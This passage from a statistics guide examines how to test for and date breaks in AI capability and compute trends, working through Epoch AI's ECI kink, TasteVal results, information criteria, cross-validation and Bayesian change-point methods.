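Most of the increase in the threshold comes from the first few extra dates. Searching the middle fifth of the series instead of testing a single date raises the one-coefficient threshold by 2.6, while widening the search from the middle 70% to the middle 90% adds only 1.0. Neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way, so adding candidates close to existing ones raises the threshold little.

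Two of the assumptions behind these thresholds fail for AI trends. The explanatory variables must be stationary, with the same average and spread over time, but a release date only increases. The series must also be long. In his 2012 lectures, Hansen tests for a break in a forecasting equation fitted to about 200 quarters of US GDP. The largest statistic has a p-value of 0.008 by Andrews's method and 0.106 by simulation. The p-values differ this much even with about 200 observations, so the thresholds are not reliable enough to use with 17.

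According to Stata's manual, tests that average the statistics across dates have much more power to detect a break than tests that take the maximum, and the average is the best choice when the change is small. However, an average does not produce a date, so it suits an analyst who only wants to know whether the trend changed.

### Simulating a trend with no break

For short series, the best remedy is to do what Christiano did and find the threshold by simulation:

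1. Fit a straight line to the real series and save its residuals.
2. Search the real series for a break and note its sup-F.
3. Make an artificial series by taking the straight line's value at each real release date and adding a residual drawn at random from the saved ones, with repeats allowed.
4. Search the artificial series in exactly the same way and note its sup-F.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F is at least as large as the real one.

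The artificial series are built without a break, so any kink or jump that the search finds in them is noise. Because the series use the real release dates, the simulation also accounts for gaps and clusters in the data, which general tables cannot do.

The permutation test is a closely related method, which Kim, Fay and colleagues (2000) developed for cancer statistics in *Permutation Tests for Joinpoint Regression with Applications to Cancer Rates*. "Joinpoint" is this literature's term for a kink. The test shuffles the residuals among the dates instead of drawing them with repeats, so each residual appears exactly once in every artificial series. The National Cancer Institute, which uses the method for US cancer trends, explains that if the real series has a kink, shuffling destroys it, so most shuffled series will fit the kinked model less well than the real one did. If the real series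 is straight, shuffling changes nothing important, and the real result will fall somewhere in the middle of the shuffled ones. To decide how many kinks a series has, Kim and colleagues run several such tests, with a stricter threshold for each to limit the overall rate of false alarms.

Both methods work only if the simulation repeats every choice that the analyst made by looking at the data. If the analyst tried both kinks and jumps and reported the better one, the simulation must do the same for each artificial series. It must also repeat the choice of models. Shuffling the residuals of a record series will often produce a "record" that scores lower than the one before it. A more faithful simulation would generate scores for all the models, including those that never led, and then pick out the records.

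Shuffling also removes any positive correlation between neighbouring residuals. If the real residuals have this correlation, as they do in a record series, the artificial series will show strong breaks by chance too rarely, and the p-value will be too small. Analysts can correct for this by building the artificial series with an assumed correlation, such as 0.5, and checking whether the result still holds.

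### Epoch's kink in April 2024

Epoch AI ran a search of this kind in its December 2025 analysis. Using the 17 models that had set records on the ECI, it tested 5,000 possible dates for a kink between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. Those percentiles fall in January 2022 and August 2025, so the search allowed kinks with only two models on one side. The best date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year. Epoch had at first made the two lines meet by shifting the second one after fitting it. When it corrected this by fitting both at once, the best date moved by one day.

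Epoch did not publish an F-statistic, but the AIC scores that it gives for the two models (scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters) are enough to work one out. They imply that the straight line's RSS is 1.72 times that of the kinked line. The kinked line has three coefficients apart from the date, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom, so

F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

If the date had been fixed in advance, the 5% threshold for F would be 4.6 and the p-value about 0.007. Epoch chose the date to make F as large as possible, so the true p-value is higher.

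It is not 5,000 times higher, because the candidates lie only hours apart, and testing for two kinks that close together is practically the same test. Even for kinks 40 days apart, on 29 February and 9 April 2024, the terms they add to the straight line have a correlation of 0.997 at Epoch's 17 dates. Muggeo's package includes a test based on this idea, which needs the statistic at only a few dates. According to R Documentation's *davies.test*, the method works even for small samples, and using more than ten dates makes no important difference.

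A related bound can be worked out by hand for a single kink, if the residuals are independent and normally distributed:

p ≤ p₀ + (L / π)(1 − r)^((n − 4)/2)

Here p₀ is the ordinary p-value, n is the number of models and r is the share of the straight line's RSS that the kink removes. L measures how much the shape of the kink term changes, as an angle in radians, when the date moves from one end of the search to the other. For Epoch's dates, L is about 3.6 and r is 0.42, so

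p ≤ 0.007 + 1.15 × 0.58^6.5 ≈ 0.04

The search therefore multiplies the p-value by about six, as if Epoch had run six separate tests. The 5% threshold for F rises from 4.6 to about 9.3, and Epoch's F of 10 is barely above that. The true p-value is probably even higher, because the residuals of a record series are not independent. A kink in 2024 is still the better guess, but the evidence for it is borderline, although the ordinary p-value makes it look strong.

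Epoch also used a bootstrap, but to estimate the size of the speed-up. It resampled the real models, refitted the kink each time and found a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x. The interval excludes 1x, which would mean no change, but this doesn't prove there was a break. The resampled series keep any bend in the real one, including a bend that arose by chance. The search also never returns a speed-up of exactly 1x, because it picks the date where a change in slope most improves the fit. The interval is a fair guide to the size of the acceleration if there was one, but testing whether there was one requires running the search on artificial series with no break.

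### Two measures of the same models

TasteVal, published in October 2026, did include such a test in its search for a break. Jaffe and Sherburn built it to measure research judgment. Each AI model proposes machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while one separate AI system writes and runs the code for all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends in computing time relative to human experts, and in the quality of the final result, across 17 models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5.

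The search was for a jump accompanied by a new slope, with at least three models on each side of the break, and it was repeated on 3,000 series built by resampling the residuals from a straight-line fit. For computing time, the best break date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The sup-F statistic was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand resampled series produced one as large. For final results, the best date was the same, but the sup-F was only 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12.

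The second result shows why a short series needs a simulation. If Jaffe and Sherburn had fixed December 2025 in advance, an F of 7.2 with 17 models would have had a p-value of 0.008. An F of 7.2 also exceeds Andrews's 5% threshold of 5.9, which allows for the search but assumes a long series. In the simulation, which allows for both the search and the small number of models, noise produces an F that large about one time in eight.

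The first result is strong enough to hardly depend on the choice of method. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether it could come from the way they measured computing time. They compare each model with one of three references (GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and chain the comparisons together, so an error in one comparison could distort the series. When they instead compared every model directly with the human experts, the doubling time after the break hardly changed. Replacing the jump with a kink shortened the median doubling time only slightly, from 2.7 months to 2.5.

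They then plotted the computing-time measure against the ECI instead of the release date. If AI models were simply improving faster at everything, the bend should have disappeared, but it remained. The measure doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards (sup-F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The change therefore seems specific to this skill, or to this way of measuring it.

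The two measures do not contradict each other. A p-value of 0.12 does not rule out a smaller break in final results, and the search found the same best date for both measures. The shared date adds little support, though, because both measures come from the same runs of the same models. Anyone who claims that "research judgment sped up in December 2025" should specify which measure they mean.

### How precisely a search can date a break

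*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) treats testing for a break and estimating its date as separate advances in method. The distinction matters because a series can show clearly that its slope changed but not when.

For a kink, the approximate standard error of the date is

SE(T) = s / (|c| √Q)

where s is the scatter around the trend, c the change in slope and Q a number that depends on the release dates. Suppose growth doubles from 4x to 8x per year in the middle of a series with nine yearly values and a twofold scatter. Then s = 0.30, c = 0.30 and Q = 0.48, so the standard error is 1.4 years. A 90% interval would extend almost three years to either side, which covers most of the series. With ten models at each date instead of one, the standard error would be a little under six months.

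Large jumps are easier to date than small ones. In the standard formula, by Jushan Bai, the width of the confidence interval for the break date is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the square of the size of the break. Halving the size of the jump therefore makes the interval four times as wide. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued that these intervals are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate, and proposed another method. In Hansen's lectures, the best date for a break in the GDP forecasting equation is the end of 1980. Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982, and Elliott and Müller's from 1981 to 2011. Hansen leaves open whether Elliott and Müller's intervals are too wide and recommends reporting both kinds.

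A third approach keeps every date that fits almost as well as the best one. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets* (2015) found that such sets tend to be more precise than Bai's intervals. They are also easy to read from the search results. The next table comes from a new fit to the record scores on Epoch's page. The fit reproduces Epoch's best date to within a day and Epoch's slopes to within about 0.1 points per year, though its highest F is 10.8 instead of 10.

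| Date of the kink | Release on that date | F | RSS above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | 1.1 | 64% |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 September 2023 | – | 5.3 | 28% |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 10.2 | 2% |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8 | 0% |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.3 | 2% |
| 12 September 2024 | First reasoning models | 7.5 | 15% |
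| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 4.9 | 31% |

The fit is almost equally good anywhere between late February and late May 2024, so the precise date of 8 April means little. With 17 models, a 90% set contains the dates whose RSS is within about 24% of the minimum, which run from late September 2023 to mid-November 2024. Epoch's bootstrap gives a 90% interval of 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Both ranges exclude the launch of ChatGPT, and a kink on that date fits barely better than a straight line. But only four of the records are older than ChatGPT, so a moderate change at that point could easily go undetected.

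Epoch's interval ends 24 days before the first reasoning models were released, while the other range ends two months after their release. One cause of the imprecision is the long gap between the records set by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Within that gap, the date of a kink depends entirely on where the lines fitted to the models on either side cross.

Uncertainty about the date also adds to the uncertainty about growth after the break. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this by resampling their tasks and runs 1,000 times. The break in computing time fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and on GPT-5.4 in 20%. Most of the rest fell on other nearby releases, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. The 95% interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months when they held the date at 11 December 2025, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when they estimated the date separately in each draw. The upper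 limit on yearly growth rises from 37x to 133x, because a later break assigns the same improvement to a shorter period. The wider interval is the right one to report whenever the date is estimated from the data.

### From a date to a cause

Epoch AI notes that the ECI's acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. This wording is suitably cautious, because the 90% interval for the date of the break spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. During that time, several companies caught up with GPT-4, released models more often and changed how they trained them, and the timing of the break fits each of these developments equally well.

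Delays between decisions and their effects also widen the range of possible causes. If a decision takes 6 to 12 months to show up in released models, the causes of a break in Epoch's interval could date from anywhere between March 2022 and February 2024. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT, so Epoch's estimate is consistent with the launch causing a later speed-up, even though it rules out the launch as the moment when progress sped up.

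TasteVal's most likely break falls on a release by OpenAI, but the alternatives include releases by Anthropic. Even with an exact date, the cause of the break might remain unclear, because a new training method, a larger budget and better data could all have reached the public in the same release.

To separate possible causes, an analyst needs a comparison whose result would differ depending on the cause. One such comparison is to fit reasoning models and other models separately. Another is to test whether larger budgets caused the ECI's bend. If they did, the trend in compute should have bent first, and the ECI trend should show no bend for developers whose budgets did not grow.

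## Choosing between a straight line, a kink, a jump and a curve

A search finds the best kink or the best jump, but it cannot show whether a straight line or a smooth curve would describe the data just as well. The size of the residuals cannot show this either. A straight line is a kinked line whose change of slope is zero, so the best-fitting kinked line never has a higher RSS than the best-fitting straight line. Analysts correct for this advantage by adding a penalty for each extra parameter or by testing each shape on AI models left out of the fit.

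### AIC, AICc and BIC

For a trend fitted by least squares, with normally distributed residuals, the three usual scores are

AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of estimated parameters and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the rest is the penalty. Lower scores are better, and only differences between scores on the same data are meaningful. Analysts often convert a difference of Δ into an evidence ratio of e^(Δ/2), so a lead of 2 points gives a ratio of 2.7 to 1 and a lead of 10 points gives 148 to 1.

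AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is designed to select the shape that would best predict new data from the same source. BIC is designed to select the true shape, and its penalty for each added parameter is heavier once a series has eight or more points. These aims can conflict, because a straight line can predict better than a badly estimated kink when the kink is small and data are scarce. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, simulated series of 100 points with a small kink. AIC found exactly one kink in 49% of them and BIC in 16%, yet the BIC fits were slightly closer to the truth on average.

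AICc adds a correction for short series. The correction hardly matters with 333 points, but it can decide the result with nine. A kink whose date is found by search has five parameters: a level, two slopes, the date and the residual variance. With nine points, its correction is 20, compared with 4.8 for a straight line. The kink would need an RSS 88% lower than the straight line's to get the better score.

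It is easy to forget to count the variance as one of the k parameters. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking under AIC or BIC, because it adds the same amount to every shape's score. But the AICc correction grows faster than k, so leaving out the variance there makes complicated shapes look better than they should.

### How many parameters is a break date?

Statisticians disagree about how much a break date should add to k when the analyst has searched for it. *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria* (Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, 2013) traces the dispute to Yao (1988), who counted a date as one parameter, like a slope, and Ninomiya (2005), who derived a version of AIC in which it counts as three. In Hall and colleagues' simulations, with 120 and 240 observations, BIC did well when a date counted as three, while AIC badly overestimated the number of breaks. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean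 Problem* (2024) also reports that AIC often finds far too many breaks.

Nakajima and Ninomiya count the date of a jump as three parameters and the date of a kink as one. Moving a jump past a data point switches that point abruptly from one line to the other, so a search over dates can put unusually high or low points on whichever side fits them better. The fit of a kink changes smoothly with its date, so the date behaves much like any other parameter.

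That result assumes the kink exists. If there is no kink, its date has no true value, and *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) warns that AIC fails catastrophically for such parameters. Counting a kink's date as one parameter is therefore safer when the analyst already knows there is a kink than when testing whether there is one.

Studies also differ in how heavily they penalize a kink. *Quantifying ASF Outbreak Dynamics in the Philippines (2019–2023) Using Joinpoint Regression*, on African swine fever, counts the date of a kink as one parameter. *The workforce trends of physician assistants in Iowa (1995-2015)* uses BIC3, a score with a heavier penalty that in effect counts the date as two.

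### The ECI kink under different penalties

In its December 2025 analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI fitted a straight line and a line with one kink to 17 record-setting models. The best-fitting kink was in April 2024. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the straight line and four for the kink, leaving out the variance. The AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the kink. That difference of 5.2 points gives an evidence ratio of e^2.6, or 13.5 to 1, in favor of the kink.

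AICc gives a much weaker result. With the variance included, k is 3 for the line and 5 for the kink:

- Line: 48.8 + 2 + (2 × 3 × 4) / 13 = 52.65
- Kink: 43.6 + 2 + (2 × 5 × 6) / 11 = 51.05

The kink's lead falls to 1.6 points, and the evidence ratio to e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1.

The result depends on the penalty. The kink improves the fit term by 17 × ln 1.72, or 9.2 points, and each score subtracts a different penalty from that gain. The last column gives an upper bound on how often a kink would beat a straight line on each score if the trend were really straight. This is the bound given earlier for a searched kink, which assumes independent, normally distributed residuals.

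| Score | Penalty on the kink | Kink's lead | Evidence ratio | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, date counts as one | 4.0 | 5.2 | 13.5 to 1 for the kink | 32% |
| BIC, date counts as one | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 to 1 for the kink | 17% |
| AICc, date counts as one | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 to 1 for the kink | 8% |
| AIC, date counts as three | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 1 for the kink | 7% |
| BIC, date counts as two | 8.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 to 1 for the kink | 5% |
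| BIC, date counts as three | 11.3 | −2.1 | 2.9 to 1 for the line | 2% |

The kink ranks first in five of the six comparisons, but only the two most lenient scores give it more than a slight lead. The evidence ratio of 13.5 is not decisive, because plain AIC might select a kink for nearly a third of straight trends of this length. The search's borderline p-value of about 0.04 is more consistent with the lower rows of the table than with the first.

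Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The kink had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These shares overstate the evidence for a kink, because a resampled series leaves out some models and repeats others, and a flexible shape can bend to fit the repeats. Epoch's earlier work on training compute shows how large this effect can be.

### Four shapes for training compute

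In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted a straight line, a kink, a jump with a new slope, and a hyperbola to the log of training compute. It chose the date of each break to minimise BIC, and required at least ten models on each side. It repeated every fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples. For ten-fold cross-validation, it divided the models into ten groups and predicted each group using shapes fitted to the other nine.

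The table gives each shape's BIC minus the straight line's, so a negative number favours the more complicated shape. The percentages are the shares of bootstrap samples in which each shape beat the line.

| Series | Kink | Jump with new slope | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 (42%) | +9.5 (46%) | +2.7 (24%) |
| Running top 10, without two outliers | −20.9 (100%) | −19.2 (100%) | +39.1 (0%) |
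| Notable language models | +10.5 (23%) | +12.1 (35%) | +10.5 (0%) |
| Top 10 language models | −14.9 (98%) | −15.5 (98%) | +18.7 (0%) |
| Google DeepMind's top models | −26.1 (100%) | −33.7 (100%) | +7.8 |

Epoch's 2024 BIC scores and chi-squared p-values are consistent with each other only if Epoch counted a break date as two parameters. In December 2025 it counted a break date as one. If it had counted two again, the kink's BIC advantage in the ECI data would have been 0.7 points instead of 3.5.

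In the data for all notable models, no shape was robustly better than a straight line. The hyperbola did about 1% better than the line in cross-validation, but the line had the best BIC. The bootstrap interval for growth after the best kink ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year, so the data provide almost no evidence about a recent change.

The running top 10 gave a much clearer result. Without the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the best-fitting kink was a slowdown in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Growth afterwards was 4.2x per year (3.6x to 4.9x). Epoch labels these as 90% intervals in its tables but as 80% intervals in its notes on method. Lohn had earlier found a similar slowdown after about 2017, with a BIC 32 points better than a straight line's.

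The evidence that growth slowed is therefore strong, but the estimated date of the break and the growth rate after it depend on the shape fitted. If the lines don't have to meet, the best estimate of the date moves to August 2018, its interval widens to almost six years, and growth after the break becomes 4.8x per year. Epoch suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale them up quickly. Going far beyond 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

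The 2018 slowdown also limits what the comparison can show about ChatGPT. Each of these shapes allows at most one break, and in the top 10 the search places it in 2018, so the result doesn't show whether there was a second, smaller break in 2022. Testing for one would require comparing a line that bends once, around 2018, with one that bends again in November 2022.

### The jump in November 2022

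For notable language models, the best-fitting jump falls in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was launched. After the jump, training compute grows 71x per year, doubling about every two months. On a log chart with the launch marked, the last segment would rise steeply from that date, as someone who believed in a ChatGPT effect would have predicted.

The rest of the row in Epoch's table tells against the jump:

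- Its BIC is 12 points worse than the straight line's, and only 35% of bootstrap samples prefer it.
- Its average squared error in cross-validation is 9% higher.
- The interval for growth after the break runs from 3.9x to 9,773x per year. This includes a large slowdown, since the straight line through the whole period grows 9.5x per year.
- The interval for the date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, which is most of the series.

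Even the 35% is probably too high. In more than 95% of the bootstrap samples, the jump scored better relative to the line than it did in the real data. The same effect makes the bootstrap shares for the ECI kink look too favourable.

The steep segment is possible because language models differ so much in size. Judging by the cross-validation errors, they typically lie about 1.7 orders of magnitude from the straight line, a factor of 50. Epoch's scores imply that the series has 171 models and that the jump reduces the RSS by less than 5%. The two lines in a jump need not meet, so the second can start low and climb steeply even if the models have not moved far from the old trend. If the models released after November 2022 were on average where the straight line predicts, a segment growing 71x per year would start a factor of about 4.5 below that line and end, eighteen months later, the same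 factor above it.

This case also shows why it matters how many parameters a break date counts as. The jump improves the fit term by about 8.5 points. If its date counts as one parameter, the AIC penalty for the jump is 6 points, and AIC favors the jump by 2.5 points, or 3.5 to 1. If the date counts as three, as Nakajima and Ninomiya's result requires for a jump, the penalty is 10 points and AIC favors the straight line by 1.5. An analyst who counted the date as one parameter could have published a chart showing a break at ChatGPT's launch, supported by a standard statistical score.

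A fixed-date test would not have prevented this. A Chow test at the best-fitting date, November 2022, gives an F of about 4.2 and a p-value of 0.016. But when the date is found by searching nearly the whole series, F must exceed about 6.4 for a break in two coefficients to be significant. The result is therefore significant only if November 2022 would have been chosen without seeing the data.

Extending the steep line would have given a badly wrong forecast. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, growth of 71x per year would have brought the largest models to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that month, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 90 times less. Growth of 4x per year would have given 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

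The jump also disappears when the series includes only the ten largest language models at each date. The best break in that series is the mid-2020 slowdown. The late-2022 change in the wider series is therefore more likely to reflect a changing mix of smaller models than a surge at the frontier.

### Predicting models left out of the fit

With cross-validation, an analyst does not have to decide how many parameters a break date counts as. If the analyst repeats the whole fit, including the search for the date, each time models are left out, a shape that fits noise will predict those models badly.

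Cross-validation can overturn a large lead in BIC. For Google DeepMind's top models, the jump beat the straight line by 34 BIC points and was preferred in every bootstrap sample, but its squared error in cross-validation was 9% higher. Epoch kept the straight line. It had wanted to know whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration, and found that the direction of the supposed change depended on details of the fit.

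Ten-fold cross-validation mostly tests how well a shape fills gaps in the data, which is a weakness when the purpose is forecasting. An AI model left out at random usually has both earlier and later models in the remaining data, so a shape can predict it well and still go wrong beyond the last data point.

In April 2026 Epoch AI used a stricter method, expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each shape to the data up to a certain date, predicted the models released afterwards, added the next observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the shapes, it chose prediction errors over the following six months as the main measure. It tested eight shapes:

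| Shape | Equation | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for others | Constant within each group |
| Kinked line | Straight, or with a break if that lowers BIC | Changes at a date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
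| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises if p is above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The four measures were the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. Separate lines predicted best on the first three, and a single straight line predicted best on the fourth. But several accelerating curves did almost as well on each of the first three, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

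The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. However, Epoch notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated.

Epoch also constrained the smooth curves to bend only upward and included no curve that levels off. Its results can therefore rank the forms of acceleration against each other and against a straight line, but they cannot rule out an S-curve.

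### Why cross-validation is noisy too

A short series yields few predictions for unseen models, which limits their value as evidence. Epoch's first window for the ECI ended in June 2024. According to its later table of scores, eleven models set a record between then and the study's publication 22 months later. Those months contain fewer than four separate six-month periods. The windows overlap, so one surprising release affects the errors in several of them.

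The first windows are also very small, because Epoch required only four or five data points for each curve. A power law with four parameters can pass almost exactly through four points and then predict later ones badly. Its errors in those windows show that it is unstable with so little data, whether or not it is the right shape in the long run.

Epoch checked how fragile its rankings were by dropping one observation at a time. It also counted a curve as "best-performing" if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this method approximate and does not treat it as a formal test. The method can show whether a ranking depends on a single model, but not whether it depends on the two-year period that all the predictions covered.

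Cross-validation does not correct for hindsight in the choice of shapes either. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted separate lines for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September. Epoch included this shape after seeing what reasoning models could do. The split has a plausible cause, which makes it more credible than an arbitrary one, but its success in cross-validation is not the same as a correct forecast made at the time.

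Large jumps can also make cross-validation find too few breaks or too many, even when the breaks are obvious. Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, studied this problem in series made of flat stretches separated by jumps, leaving out every second point. If a point just after a large jump is left out, the fit may predict it from the stretch before the jump, and squaring the resulting error can make it outweigh all the others. Moving a jump by a single position can therefore change the result drastically. Pein and Shah found that absolute errors largely avoid the problem. For a series of a dozen or two AI models, an analyst can easily report both squared and absolute errors and check whether they favour the same shape.

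### Similar fits, different forecasts

Epoch's December 2025 analysis did not test a smooth curve. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 record scores does almost as well as the kink:

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Kink in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 237 | 180 | 138 |
| AICc, with the variance counted | 52.6 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| ECI points per year at the end of 2025 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Forecast for 9 June 2026 | 156.9 | 163.4 | 162.9 |
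| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 163.0 | 173.8 | 171.6 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 | 184.8 | 217.7 | 202.6 |

The kink fits more closely, but the quadratic has one fewer parameter, so their AICc scores differ by only 0.4. The two shapes differ mainly in their forecasts. The kink's slope stays at 15.5 points a year, while the quadratic's reaches about 22 by the end of 2027.

On 9 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5, which provides a test of the three forecasts. Epoch had re-estimated the index in the meantime, but both versions fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores are roughly comparable. The straight line's forecast was more than 5 points too low, while those of the kink and the curve were within a point. This is better evidence for an upward bend than any of the scores from 2025, because nobody could have fitted a shape to it in advance. It doesn't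 show whether the kink or the curve is the better fit, because their forecasts differed by half a point and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide. By the end of 2028 their forecasts will differ by 15 points, about a year of progress at the kink's rate.

METR's time horizons raise the same difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, found that a line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off fitted equally well. The 95% range for when AI will reach a horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the line, and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. In a separate refit of METR's data, Korenblit compared a straight line with a kinked one, using a method that weights shapes by how well they predict. The kink fell in early 2024, and the kinked line received 64% of the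 weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

Curves that level off are the hardest to judge because the early part of an S-curve looks like steady growth or even acceleration. Later models passed the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' single S-curve, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the same early data.

When several shapes score within a few points of each other, a forecaster can report a forecast from each, or average the forecasts with weights based on their scores. Reporting only the best-scoring shape's interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of shape.

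## Bayesian change-point methods

A Bayesian analysis averages over the possible dates and shapes of a break instead of picking the best one. The analyst assigns probabilities before seeing the data, called priors, and uses the data to update them to posteriors. The posteriors show how likely it is that a break occurred and when it is likely to have happened, which is what readers usually want to know. However, with 17 data points, the choice of priors can change the answer.

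### The simplest model

The model for a single kink is the one from earlier sections, with a noise term e:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T) + e

The analyst needs a prior for each unknown. For the ECI records, a reasonable set might be:

- Whether there is a kink at all: 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against.
- Its date T: any day from January 2022 to August 2025, all equally likely.
- The early slope b: flat, meaning that no value is favoured.
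- The change in slope c: a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points a year. The later slope is b + c.
- The size of the noise: flat on a log scale.

The flat priors cancel when the analyst compares the two shapes, because both lines have the unknowns those priors apply to. The priors on c and T do affect the comparison, because only the kinked line has those two unknowns.

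By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a date is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the kink happened then:

P(T | data) ∝ P(T) × P(data | T)

With so few points, the search over dates from the earlier section is enough. For a quick version, the analyst turns the residual sum of squares (RSS) at each date into a weight of

(RSS at T / lowest RSS)^(−n/2)

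Dividing the weights by their total gives the posterior under a flat prior on the break date. With 17 points, a date whose RSS is 5% above the minimum has 1.05^(−8.5) = 0.66 of the best date's weight, and a date whose RSS is 31% above the minimum has a tenth. With 170 points, a date whose RSS is 5% above the minimum would have less than 2% of the best date's weight.

The quick rule uses only the best-fitting slopes at each date. A full calculation averages over every possible change in slope:

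P(data | T) ∝ ∫ p(c) [RSS + R(c − ĉ)²]^(−(n−2)/2) dc

Here p(c) is the prior on the change in slope, ĉ is the best estimate of that change at that date, and R again measures how far the hinge term is from a straight line. The next table shows both versions applied to the 17 record scores from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, assuming there was a kink.

| Date of the kink | Prior | Quick rule | Full calculation |
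|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2022, before ChatGPT | 24% | 2% | 7% |
| December 2022 to December 2023 | 30% | 17% | 21% |
| January to June 2024 | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| July to December 2024 | 14% | 21% | 21% |
| January to August 2025 | 18% | 4% | 8% |

The first half of 2024 is the most likely period in both versions, but April 2024, the month of Epoch's best date, has only an 8% probability in the full calculation. The 90% range runs from late July 2023 to late November 2024 under the quick rule, and from August 2022 to March 2025 in the full calculation. The wider range includes the launch of ChatGPT, but this is hardly evidence for a kink at the launch, since the probability of an earlier date fell from 24% to 7%. It didn't fall further because so few records are older than ChatGPT.

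### From BIC to the probability of a break

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. The evidence ratio from a difference in BIC is a rough Bayes factor that can be computed without integration.

Epoch reports that this ratio is 5.7 for the ECI kink. If the prior odds were even, the posterior probability of a kink would be 85%. If they were 4 to 1 against a kink, the posterior odds would be 5.7 / 4, or about 1.4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 59%.

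Even that is probably too high. BIC approximates a Bayes factor in which the prior on each extra parameter carries about as much information as one data point. For the change in slope in the ECI series, that prior has a standard deviation of about 9 points a year. The full calculation with a similar standard deviation, 10 points a year, gives a Bayes factor of 2.7, about half the BIC estimate. They differ because BIC's approximation is meant for long series, and 17 data points are too few for it to be accurate. With prior odds of 4 to 1 against a kink, a Bayes factor of 2.7 leaves the odds at about 1.5 to 1 against.

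A probability of this kind also depends on which shapes the analyst allows. By the same approximation, the quadratic from the previous section has a Bayes factor of about 2.5 over the straight line. If the line, the quadratic and the kink each start with a probability of one third, they end with 11%, 27% and 62%. The probability that the trend bent in some way is then 89%, but this includes the 27% for the quadratic, which bends gradually and has no break date.

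An analyst can also include a kink in every fit and estimate its size, instead of testing whether one exists. With the priors listed above, and averaged over all possible kink dates, the slope of the ECI rose by about 6 points a year, with a 94% probability that it rose. The size is often more useful to a forecaster than a Bayes factor, because a kink of half a point a year would make little difference even if it were real.

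### How the priors can decide the result

This table repeats the full calculation with wider and narrower priors on the change in slope. The prior on the date stays flat.

| Standard deviation of the prior (ECI points per year) | Bayes factor for a kink | Probability of a kink, even prior odds | Probability, prior odds 4 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 74% | 42% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |
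| 50 | 0.75 | 43% | 16% |
| 500 | 0.08 | 7% | 2% |

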